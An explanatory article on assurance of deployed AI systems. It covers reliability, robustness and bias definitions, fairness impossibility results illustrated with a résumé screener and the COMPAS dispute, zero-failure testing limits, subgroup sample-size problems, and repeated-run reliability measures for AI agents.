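# Assurance of deployed AI systems: testing reliability, bias and resilience

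## What assurance of a deployed AI system tries to show

AI assurance means gathering and weighing evidence about an AI system in real use, then telling other people how far that evidence justifies relying on the system. It covers ordinary trustworthiness, meaning whether the system does its job dependably, whether it treats groups of people differently, and whether it keeps working when conditions change or a part fails.

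A company might use an AI system to score job applicants' résumés and pass the high scorers to a recruiter. The buyer at the company wants to know whether the software will find good candidates among the company's own applicants, who may be very different from those the vendor tested it on. Recruiters need to know how far they can rely on a score and what sort of résumé the software misreads. A regulator asks whether the system turns away more women or more disabled people than the law allows, and whether the company can prove its answer. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) describes an illustrative case in which an outside auditor obtains a company's data, examines the outcomes of its sifting algorithm, and finds that it favours candidates who live in a certain area. This matters because a home address can correlate with ethnicity, age or disability.

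### Assurance, evaluation and audit

The UK government defines assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of a system. Measuring means collecting data on how the system functions. Evaluating means judging the data against benchmarks and working out the risks. Communicating means putting the result in a form that a buyer, a regulator or the public can use, such as a report or eventually a certificate.

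*The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), published by CDEI, a UK government advisory centre on data ethics, distinguishes trust (whether people rely on a system) from trustworthiness (whether it deserves that reliance). People can trust a bad system or reject a good one, and assurance should correct both mistakes. Sound assurance may therefore lower trust. Readers of government papers on the subject could miss this because the papers focus on adoption and economic growth.

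Evaluation, in the narrow sense, is measurement, such as running a thousand past résumés through the screener and counting its mistakes. An audit is a check against a rule set by a statute, a technical standard or the company's own policy. According to Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, audits cover the outcomes a system produces, mostly happen after deployment, and are meant to find fault. Assurance, in their account, also covers how people designed, built and introduced the system, continues throughout its life, and is meant to help the organisation improve. On this view, an audit is one large component of assurance.

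The last of these contrasts is more about attitude than evidence, since a finding of bias is the same whoever commissioned it. The terms are also used inconsistently. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers say "audit" for much of what they call assurance. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework for UK public bodies, uses "testing" only for the whole system and "evaluation" only for the model inside it.

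Examining process turns up things that accuracy scores and other output tests miss. Kim and colleagues tried their method on two real systems, one for tagging business documents and one for allocating housing assistance, by interviewing eleven people who had worked on or used the systems. A designer of the tagging tool said the team had been "building something that no one was asking for". An end-user in the housing project wanted to know how the model affected people further down the line, but had no way to find out. The pilots did not collect data on the systems' outcomes, so they tried out only the process half of the method.

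### The deployed system as the object

A language model on a vendor's server is one part of the résumé screener. The rest includes the prompt (the instructions that tell the model what to look for), the software that turns a PDF into text, the score an application needs to go forward, and the recruiter, who may or may not read the result closely. The deployer is the organisation that uses this system, and the developer is the firm that built the model or product. Each often has evidence that the other lacks.

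Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give an example of a failure that can't be attributed to any single component. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated repair procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it. The repair is wrong, although each component seems to have worked. Testing the language model alone would not have revealed the problem.

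Evidence about a deployed system also goes out of date. Pan and colleagues hold that any change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow should be recorded and the affected parts retested, because results from the old configuration may no longer apply. This rule is demanding for a deployer whose vendor updates the model every few weeks. Crick (2026) points out in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* that a good result in one organisation is also only a partial guide to another, because the two may run the same system on different data, in different workflows and with different degrees of human oversight.

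### Reliability, robustness, resilience and bias

Reliability means doing the intended task correctly and consistently, over a stated period and under stated conditions. A reliable screener scores a résumé correctly and gives it the same score on Monday and on Thursday. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. Defining failure takes thought, because a screener could be said to fail when it misses one good candidate, or only when it misses more than one in five over a month.

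Robustness means maintaining performance when inputs or surroundings vary. If a system that scores résumés is robust, the score hardly changes when an applicant writes "led six people" instead of "managed a team of six", or uses a two-column layout.

Resilience concerns faults and attacks. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, describes resilient systems as ones that withstand unexpected adverse events and, where they must degrade, do so safely and gracefully. For example, if the software that extracts text from PDFs stops responding, a resilient screener sets the files aside for a person and catches up later, whereas a fragile one reads a blank page, scores it at zero and rejects the applicant.

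Bias is a systematic difference in treatment or error rates between groups of people or points of view. For example, the screener might pass men more often than equally qualified women. NIST distinguishes systemic bias, computational and statistical bias, and human-cognitive bias, and notes that each can arise without any prejudice. In the screener's case, these might be lopsided past hiring in the firm's records, a training sample with few older applicants, and a recruiter who stops reading after seeing a low score. Deleting the sensitive attribute from the data is a weak remedy. Adel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) warn in *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* that deep-learning models can infer race with high precision from neighbourhood and address, even after a developer has removed race from the data.

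Authors define these terms differently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats robustness as one of four dimensions of reliability, alongside consistency from run to run, predictability (whether the system can predict when it is likely to fail) and safety (how bad the failures are). A technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2024) also lists robustness under reliability, together with fault tolerance and recoverability. Separate terms are still useful because a screener can be perfectly consistent on clean files but perform very badly on scanned ones, and a single reliability figure would hide this. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score for a similar reason, since an average would almost completely hide a rare catastrophe.

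### Error rates, thresholds and confidence intervals

A program that sorts numbers has one correct output, and any other output means a bug. Levene, Adel and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* that testers instead judge an AI system by the proportion of its decisions that are correct. Most assurance claims are therefore about rates.

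Suppose the screener scores 1,000 applicants from 0 to 100, and 200 of them are truly qualified. The company passes everyone who scores 70 or more. That cut-off is the threshold.

| | Truly qualified | Not qualified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed (70 or more) | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Rejected (below 70) | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of applicants who are qualified, is 20%. The true positive rate, the share of qualified applicants whom the screener passes, is 80% (160 of 200). The false positive rate, the share of unqualified applicants whom it passes, is 10% (80 of 800). Overall, the screener classifies 880 of 1,000 applicants correctly. That 88% is less impressive than it sounds, because a screener that rejected everybody would classify 800 correctly.

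Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. If the company lowers it to 60, the screener might pass 180 of the qualified applicants and 200 of the unqualified. The true positive rate rises to 90% and the false positive rate to 25%, and recruiters now have 380 files to read, fewer than half of them from qualified people. Because the error rates change with the threshold even when the model stays the same, a buyer can learn very little from a vendor's error rates without knowing the threshold.

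The rates also carry uncertainty, because another 200 qualified applicants would have given a slightly different count. A 95% confidence interval expresses this. It comes from a procedure that would capture the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* cases, a common approximation is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 200, the interval runs from about 74% to 86%. Suppose that 50 of the qualified applicants are over fifty years old and that the screener passes 40 of them. The rate is again 80%, but the interval widens to between 69% and 91%. This problem is very common in tests for bias, because they compare groups and the groups of most concern are often the smallest. Larger samples reduce only the error due to chance. Last year's applicants may still differ from next year's, and it may still be unclear who was "truly qualified",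 since that label usually comes from human recruiters, whose judgement may be biased in the same way as the software's.

A bias test computes such rates for each group and compares them. Deciding which rate should be equal is harder, because several reasonable measures of fairness conflict when base rates differ between groups.

### Where the methods come from

The oldest source of ideas for AI assurance is dependability engineering, the study of how machines fail and how to keep failures rare and mild. Rabanser and colleagues trace their four dimensions to practice in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and process control. Aviation regulators in the United States, for instance, aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Engineers in these industries list the ways each part can fail, deliberately stress the parts, and record faults in service. Pan and colleagues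 find that most of these methods carry over to AI once some terms are redefined. A repair may mean retraining a model, and exposure may be measured in tool calls or task-hours instead of miles.

Tests for bias draw more on social science. In experiments called audit studies, researchers who study hiring discrimination send employers pairs of applications that match in everything except a marker of group membership, typically the name, and count the replies. Because nothing else differs, a consistent gap in replies suggests that the marker caused it. The design suits software very well, since a tester can run thousands of pairs through a screening system in an afternoon without taking up employers' time.

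The vocabulary of assurance comes from accounting. Kim and colleagues explain that an audit checks a business's statements against its activities, whereas assurance extends to the processes that produced the records. CDEI takes five elements of an assurance engagement from accounting. The first is the involvement of three parties: one responsible for the subject, one who examines it, and one who relies on the result. The other four are a subject that can be measured consistently, suitable criteria, enough evidence of the right quality, and a stated conclusion. The criteria are the weak point for the résumé screener. Accountants have long-established rules for a correct balance sheet, but the experts whom Kim and colleagues interviewed described AI standards as internal, ad hoc and specific to each use.

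### Who does the work

Developers and deployers do much of the testing themselves, and some hire outside firms. *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from DSIT, then the UK's technology department, counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, with a combined value of about £1.01 billion in 2024. Independent assessors made up a relatively small part of that market. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025) introduced a framework for testing and assuring AI in public bodies. Its 11 principles include designing tests for the context and monitoring for change over time.

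Measurement institutes have recently become more involved in AI assurance. In January 2026 the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, announced that it would lead a new Centre for AI Measurement. The contract is worth £10.5 million before tax over four years from April 2026, according to the procurement notice on Find a Tender (2026). NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, an event set for 10 November 2026, lists three areas of work: the science of measuring AI, help for industry in trying out new assurance methods, and coordination across the field. The science includes basic questions, such as how to define what a test measures and how to state its uncertainty. In *Getting the Measure of AI*, the centre's head, Hoffmann, reports that experts have called for a move from measuring models to measuring effects in the world.

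In the United States, NIST has launched a programme that tests volunteers' models on data the developers have not seen, which guards against models that met the answers in training. The first tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The results help a buyer choose between models, but a deployer still has to test the system it builds around one. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) offers a draft method for testing such systems. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification means checking whether the builders followed the specification, and validation means checking whether the result meets the user's need. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes four stages by which an organisation can design its own assessment instead of using a standard test.

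### Kinds of evidence

No single method meets the needs of the buyer, the recruiter and the regulator. CDEI arranges techniques along a spectrum from formal verification to impact assessment. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a requirement. It works where people can state the requirement exactly, and it cannot guarantee that a system's outputs are fair. Impact assessments rely on expert judgement about harms that nobody can yet observe. Most of the available evidence falls between these two ends, and it varies in what it can support. Incident reports, for example, reveal causes, but Pan and colleagues caution that a count of incidents gives no failure rate unless someone also recorded how much the system was used.

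| Kind of evidence | Question it answers best |
|---|---|
| Mathematical results | What is impossible for any system or any test, however good the data? |
| Repeated runs and stress tests | How often does the system succeed under controlled conditions, and what makes it fail? |
| Matched-pair experiments | Does a group marker, such as a name, change the answer by itself? |
| Field tests | Do laboratory results hold with real people, equipment and surroundings? |
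| Outcome records and clinical trials | What happened to people once the system was in use? |
| Legally required audits | What does the deployer's system score on the measure the law specifies? |
| Incident reports | In what ways do systems fail that testers did not foresee? |
| Surveys | What do the people who build, buy and use these systems say they do and see? |
| Assurance cases (structured arguments from evidence to a claim) | Does the evidence add up to the claim that the system is fit for this use? |
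| Certificates | Has an outside body confirmed that a product or organisation meets a stated standard? |

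## Mathematical limits on measuring fairness and reliability

Some limits on assurance are mathematical, so they apply to every AI system no matter how carefully testers work. If two groups have different base rates, an imperfect system cannot be fair to both by all the usual measures at once. If a system never fails in testing, the tester can conclude only that its failure rate is below some bound, and lowering that bound by a factor of ten takes ten times as many trials.

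### Measures of group fairness

The simplest fairness measure compares selection rates, the share of each group that the system flags or passes. Researchers call equal rates statistical parity. A résumé screener achieves it if it passes 24% of men and 24% of women, whether or not the same share of each group is qualified. Impact ratios and the four-fifths rule in US employment law also compare selection rates.

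The equal error rates criterion compares only people whose true status is the same. A screener meets it by passing the same share of qualified men as of qualified women, and the same share of unqualified men as of unqualified women. The criterion is attractive because people with the same true status face the same chance of a mistake, whatever their group.

Another fairness criterion is that a score should mean the same thing in every group. Scores are calibrated within groups if, in each group, about 70% of the people who receive a score of 70% are truly positive, and likewise for every other score. For a system with a single threshold, the corresponding criterion is predictive parity, which requires each group to have the same positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. The screener passed 240 applicants, of whom 160 were qualified, so its PPV was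 67%. If the PPV were 80% for men and 55% for women, a recruiter would have reason to trust a man's pass more than a woman's. Calibration doesn't guarantee predictive parity, because the scores above the threshold may be distributed differently in the two groups.

These definitions are much older than the current debate about AI. Smola and Smola (2026) recount in *The Pokémon Theorem* that in the 1960s and 1970s researchers proposed several of them for educational and employment tests, and showed that they could not all hold at once.

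### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became a public argument in 2016 over COMPAS, a Northpointe product that scores criminal defendants in US courts from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica analysed scores from Broward County, Florida, and found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated Black defendants low-risk about half as often as white defendants. Northpointe replied that its high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups, because about the same share of high-risk defendants in each went on to reoffend.

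Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed the records of 6,150 of these defendants and found that both sides' figures were correct. COMPAS was roughly calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at any cut-off of 4 or higher, but its error rates differed widely by race. The gap remained large at a cut-off of 7, above the 4 that ProPublica had used and some critics had called too low. Criminal history did not explain all of the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

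### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova's explanation is an identity that anyone can derive by counting. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. It contains *pN* true positives, and the system correctly flags TPR × *pN* of them, where TPR is the true positive rate. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who are truly negative gives the false positive rate:

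FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

Two groups with the same PPV and the same TPR must therefore have different false positive rates if their values of *p* differ. The table shows two groups of 1,000 people, with PPV and TPR both at 80%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
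| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |
| PPV | 400 of 500 = 80% | 160 of 200 = 80% |
| True positive rate | 400 of 500 = 80% | 160 of 200 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 800 = 5% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the system finds the same share of true cases in each, yet it wrongly flags innocent members of group A four times as often as those of group B. Correcting this difference makes another measure worse. To bring group A's false positive rate down to 5% at the same PPV, the system could flag only 100 true cases and 25 false ones, and would miss the other 400 true cases. If the system instead let group B's false positive rate rise to 20%, it would flag 160 people wrongly and 160 correctly, so a flag in that group would be correct only half the time.

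In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Even with equal positive predictive values and equal true positive rates, this difference would have made the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The true positive rate was also higher for Black defendants, which widened the gap.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score *s*₁ for truly positive people in both groups, and the same average score *s*₀ for truly negative people in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate *p*, so *p* = *p s*₁ + (1 − *p*) *s*₀, which rearranges to *s*₀ = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *s*₁). With base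 rates of 50% and 20%, *s*₀ would have to equal both 1 − *s*₁ and a quarter of 1 − *s*₁. That is possible only if *s*₁ is 1 and *s*₀ is 0, which is perfect prediction. Without perfect prediction, the three conditions can hold together only if the base rates are equal. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores were produced, so it applies to human judges as much as to software.

In later work, Smola and Smola extend these results, showing that when base rates differ, any two of the three broad demands (equal selection, equal error rates, equal meaning) conflict unless the score is perfect or carries no useful information. They also prove that no finite checklist of criteria can certify fairness, because some further comparison will show a gap as long as the groups' data differ at all, though that gap may concern a difference nobody has reason to care about. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic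 Fairness* (2026) narrows the results, showing that for outcomes that are not yes-or-no, such as the length of a hospital stay, the disparities can cancel out and the impossibility holds only under extra conditions.

### Replies to the impossibility results

One reply is that nobody needs exact equality. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 real datasets in which researchers relaxed the criteria slightly and found many models that nearly satisfied all of them. Similarly, Chouldechova's analysis of COMPAS found that letting PPV differ between the groups by only five percentage points allowed a wide range of error rates. However, Kleinberg and colleagues proved that the criteria can hold within a very small tolerance only if the data are close to one of the two exceptions. How closely a model can satisfy all the criteria depends mainly on the gap in base rates. If group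 B's base rate were 40% instead of 20%, its false positive rate would be 13%, against 20% for group A, and some deployers might accept that difference. With a base rate of 20%, the difference is too large for a small tolerance to cover.

Where a conflict between measures remains, a deployer can choose one based on the harm at stake. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, consider three uses of clinical risk scores. For hospital readmission scores, which are used to decide who gets extra support after going home, they give priority to equal miss rates because patients who are missed go without that support. They choose the same measure for sepsis alerts, at a fixed alarm rate, because survival in septic shock falls with each hour that treatment is delayed. For predicted risk of death in intensive care, they choose calibration because doctors use the number itself when discussing with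 families how far treatment should go.

The same reasoning applies to courts. Chouldechova shows that if a high-risk label brings a harsher penalty, non-reoffenders in one group face an extra penalty proportional to the gap in false positive rates. A label that brings help, such as supervision meant to prevent reoffending, has different consequences. Reporting only the chosen measure would be a mistake, though, and *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) warns that a single metric can hide the trade-off a practitioner most needs to see.

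A more basic objection is that the recorded outcomes may be wrong. Courts want to know who reoffends, but the records show only whom the police caught. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose that 60% of both groups reoffended, and that police caught 85% of the reoffenders in one group and 65% in the other. The recorded base rates would be 51% and 39%, the same as in the Broward County data. Nobody knows whether anything like this happened, and nobody could find out from these records alone.

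Adjusting the data until the base rates match does not always remove disparities either. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* describes a hiring study in which Sariola and colleagues resampled their data to do this. The result looked fair on traditional measures, but they still found a disparity of about 10% when they measured it with data from an audit study.

### What a test without failures can show

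Reliability claims run into a limit of sample size. Suppose a system has a true failure rate *p* and a tester runs *n* independent trials. The chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. No failures in 300 trials supports a failure rate below about 1%, and a bound of 0.1% needs about 3,000 trials. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero complications in their series of operations. After 60 operations without complications, a surgeon can rule out a complication rate above 5%, but not a rate of 3%.

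Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that the 95% confidence level limits the chance of a bad system getting through. Software whose failure rate is worse than the bound would pass every test no more than 5% of the time. To calculate the probability that this particular system is good enough, a tester must also state what they believed about it before testing. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, recommend basing those beliefs on real background knowledge, because different ways of expressing ignorance can lead to conflicting advice.

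A zero-failure test can also reject good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the 1% target, has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 300 trials. After one failure, the tester needs about 470 trials in total to support the same 1% bound. The tester also has to choose the number of trials in advance. *Bellman Language Models* (2026), which applies the rule to an AI agent's conversations, notes that the 95% confidence level becomes only approximate if someone decides after each conversation whether to stop.

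### Very high dependability

The most dangerous failures must be so rare that testing would take too long to show a system meets the target. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered targets such as aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They modelled an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and then sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the probability that the program survives another *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t* + *t*₀). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is therefore an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000. To have even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would need to have already watched a billion, which is about 114,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take more than a century.

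Strong prior belief can make up for limited testing, but Littlewood and Strigini doubt anyone can justify it. An observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand must essentially believe in the million before testing. A developer's good record adds little. If a method has succeeded on all of ten earlier projects, an observer with no other information should put the chance of success on the next at 11/12, or 92%. Debugging also has diminishing returns, because the common faults show up first and the rare ones remain. In one command and control system, total running time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

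Backup systems improve reliability less than one might hope. Engineers can have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output, but in experiments the versions tended to fail on the same difficult inputs.

Many uses of AI need far less than a billion hours of testing, and a few thousand good trials would be enough to settle most questions about a résumé screener. Driving requires much more. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal event per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three an autonomous fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to support a claim of equal safety.

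### Correlated trials and drift

The rule of three assumes that each trial is drawn independently from the conditions the system will meet in use. Real trials often violate this assumption. Difficult inputs may arrive together, as when bad weather makes a car's mistakes cluster, and one error can corrupt a program's internal state and cause the next. Test cases can also be related. If a tester makes 300 résumés by rewording 30 originals, the screener may handle all ten versions of an original alike. Repeating one task many times, as in the pass^k measures of AI agents, shows how consistently a system performs that task but little about how it performs others.

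Salako and Zhao model dependence between trials with one extra number, the probability λ that a failure follows a failure. When λ equals the failure rate *p*, the trials are independent. When λ is 1, the outcome never changes after the first trial, so 300 successes count as one. With *p* at 1% and λ at one half, a system would pass all 300 trials about 22% of the time, compared with 5% if the trials were independent, so the 300 trials provide only as much evidence as about 150 independent ones.

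A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), concludes that an ever longer perfect record can eventually lower an assessor's confidence in the software. This happens if the assessor has any suspicion that successes come in runs, and no reason to think the software might be free of faults. The long record starts to suggest that the tests are too easy or that the checker is missing failures. A few isolated failures can then be reassuring, because they show that the tests can catch something. This is a worst-case result, based on the most pessimistic view compatible with the assessor's stated beliefs, so it doesn't follow that testers should normally stop early. But it does give them a reason to plant known faults and see whether the tests find them.

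Drift also weakens a reliability claim by changing what the claim is about. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is specific to its environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure from one environment to another. *Bellman Language Models* concludes that, for agents, the count of trials starts again when the mix of tasks changes. A repair also restarts the count, unless the tester can show that the fix introduced no new fault. If the model is updated monthly, testers could need 3,000 trials without a failure each month.

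### Small and overlapping groups

Sample size limits fairness tests even more severely, because a tester must divide the sample into groups. Testing only the large groups can miss bias against smaller ones within them. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a population divided evenly by race and sex, and a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. It accepts half of each race and half of each sex, so it passes every test on a single attribute, even though it rejects all Black women and all white men.

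Checking combinations of attributes is the obvious remedy, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, more than the 1,000 applicants in the screener example. Kearns and colleagues weight each gap by the group's share of the population, which keeps the required sample manageable but gives little weight to large gaps in tiny groups. They also prove that finding the worst violation in a rich set of groups is computationally hard in general, though they did it with ordinary learning algorithms on a real dataset with 18 protected attributes.

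Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme the outcomes in a group of a given size must be before a test can detect bias. The screener rejects 76% of all applicants. If it rejects all ten applicants from a small group, the probability of that happening by chance is 0.76¹⁰, or 6.4%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. If it rejected all of a group of eleven, the probability would be 4.9%, which is below the threshold.

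Comparisons of error rates need larger groups still, because only some members count. A test for missed candidates uses the qualified applicants alone. A standard approximation, which Roy and colleagues use in *KAISEN*, puts the smallest gap that a test will detect 80% of the time at

2.8 × √(2*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*),

where *r* is the rate in question and *n* is the number of relevant people in the smaller group. At a true positive rate of 80%, detecting a gap of ten percentage points takes about 250 qualified people in each group. With a base rate of 20%, that means 1,250 applicants from the smaller one. Detecting a gap of five points takes four times as many.

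Roy and colleagues applied the formula to simulated records of 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases. The largest gaps were between groups defined by both race and insurance status, the smallest of which had about three true cases. The smallest detectable gap there was 1.02, but two rates can differ by at most 1. The gap between age groups was 0.11 and was not significant for any disease, but the smallest detectable gap was 0.33, so the lack of significance was not evidence that the model treated age groups alike.

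Making many comparisons also produces false alarms. If a system is perfectly fair and a tester compares 20 independent pairs of groups at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one gap will appear significant. The tester can compensate by testing each pair at the 0.25% level, but each comparison then needs nearly twice as large a sample. Choosing groups after seeing the results is worse because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group made up of everyone it misclassified.

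*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) shows how much a finding can depend on group size alone. Its method detected the same planted gap of 15 points in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had five people, and in about 95% when it had 120. When a subgroup is too small to test, the paper recommends treating the result as unresolved and reporting the subgroup's size, its raw gap and the smallest gap the test could have found. More data or broader groups may settle the question. Otherwise an auditor has to examine how the system reaches its decisions, for example by checking whether the screener marks down career breaks, since this could count against disabled applicants even if only six applied.

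## Repeated-run tests of reliability

An AI agent works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser or a customer database. It may complete a task on one attempt and fail the same task on the next. Most benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with known answers, record only the share of tasks that an agent completes in a single run. Testers can run each task several times to find out how many the agent completes consistently.

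### What a single success rate leaves out

Two agents can both succeed 90% of the time but differ in reliability. An erratic agent might have a 90% chance of solving each task, while a steady agent always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth. They get about the same score in a single run, but if each attempts every task eight times, the erratic agent can be expected to pass all eight attempts on only 43% of tasks (0.9⁸), compared with 90% for the steady agent. The steady agent is also easier to manage, because once a deployer learns which tasks it can't do, staff can take those over.

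Pass^k is the probability of succeeding on all *k* attempts, while pass@k is the probability of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@k ranks these agents in the opposite order, with the erratic agent scoring nearly 100% at eight attempts and the steady one 90%. It suits work such as programming, where someone can test several attempts and keep one that passes. An agent that issues refunds has only one attempt at each, so pass^k describes its reliability better.

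A tester who has seen *c* successes in *n* runs of a task can estimate pass^k by dividing the number of ways to choose *k* of the successes by the number of ways to choose *k* of the runs. With four successes in five runs, the estimate of pass^2 is 6/10, or 60%. Squaring the observed success rate of 80% gives 64%, but this shortcut overstates pass^k on average.

The measure came from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service work. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, reports that GPT-4o completed about 61% of the benchmark's retail tasks in a single trial but fewer than 25% in all eight trials. If the model had had the same 61% chance on every task, the eight-trial figure would have been about 2%. It must therefore have solved some tasks almost every time and others only occasionally. TinyFish also cites an experiment at the Swedish university KTH, in which 60,000 runs on a software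 benchmark showed that single-run scores can differ by up to six percentage points, which is more than many announced improvements.

Newer models still score lower when they have to succeed every time. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports pass^5, the share of tasks solved on all five runs, for 18 models on routine business tasks. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 52%, and most scored in the teens or lower. Even the most generous scoring raised the best result only to about 60%, which suggests that many failures came from tasks the model could rarely do. Toloka sells data and testing services to AI developers, so it has an interest in such findings.

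### Twelve measures

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, broke their four dimensions of reliability into twelve measures, each running from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Measure | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Types of action | How similar the mix of actions is from run to run |
| | Order of actions | How similar the sequence of actions is from run to run |
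| | Resources | How little cost, time and number of calls vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and tool interfaces change, relative to normal |
| | Prompts | Accuracy on reworded instructions, relative to normal |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
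| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, where there is one |

Outcome consistency starts from *p̂*, the share of a task's runs that succeed, and averages over all *T* tasks:

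*C* = (1/*T*) × Σ (2*p̂* − 1)².

If an airline's agent approves the same valid refund request on all five runs, or refuses it on all five, the task scores 1 for outcome consistency. Four approvals out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Constant failure counts as consistency because the measure is meant to be separate from accuracy. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public table of the results, the least accurate agent completes 16.7% of tasks but has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than ten of the other fourteen agents.

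To measure calibration, the researchers sort runs into bins by the agent's stated confidence. In each bin they compare the average confidence *c̄* with the share of successes *ȳ*, and weight the gap by the bin's share of all runs, *n*/*N*:

calibration = 1 − Σ (*n*/*N*) × |*ȳ* − *c̄*|.

An agent that claims 90% confidence on everything and succeeds 70% of the time scores 0.8. One that claims 70% on everything and succeeds 70% of the time scores a perfect 1, yet its user has no idea which results to check. Discrimination captures that problem. The researchers pair every success with every failure and calculate

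discrimination = (pairs in which the success had higher confidence) ÷ (all pairs).

Confidence that carries no information scores about 0.5.

Fault robustness is a ratio capped at 1:

fault robustness = min(accuracy with faults ÷ normal accuracy, 1).

An agent that falls from 80% to 72% when its tools fail scores 0.9. The other two robustness measures use the same ratio.

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score, leaving safety separate. The Brier score is not entirely independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures that way. An agent that always states its own average success rate gets 0.75 if that rate is 50%, and 0.91 if it is 90%. Better accuracy therefore automatically accounts for some of any rise in overall reliability.

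### The Princeton experiment

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test agents built on 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 questions that an agent answers by searching the web, reading files and running code, and a program checks each answer against the correct one. In τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings under the airline's rules. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the right state.

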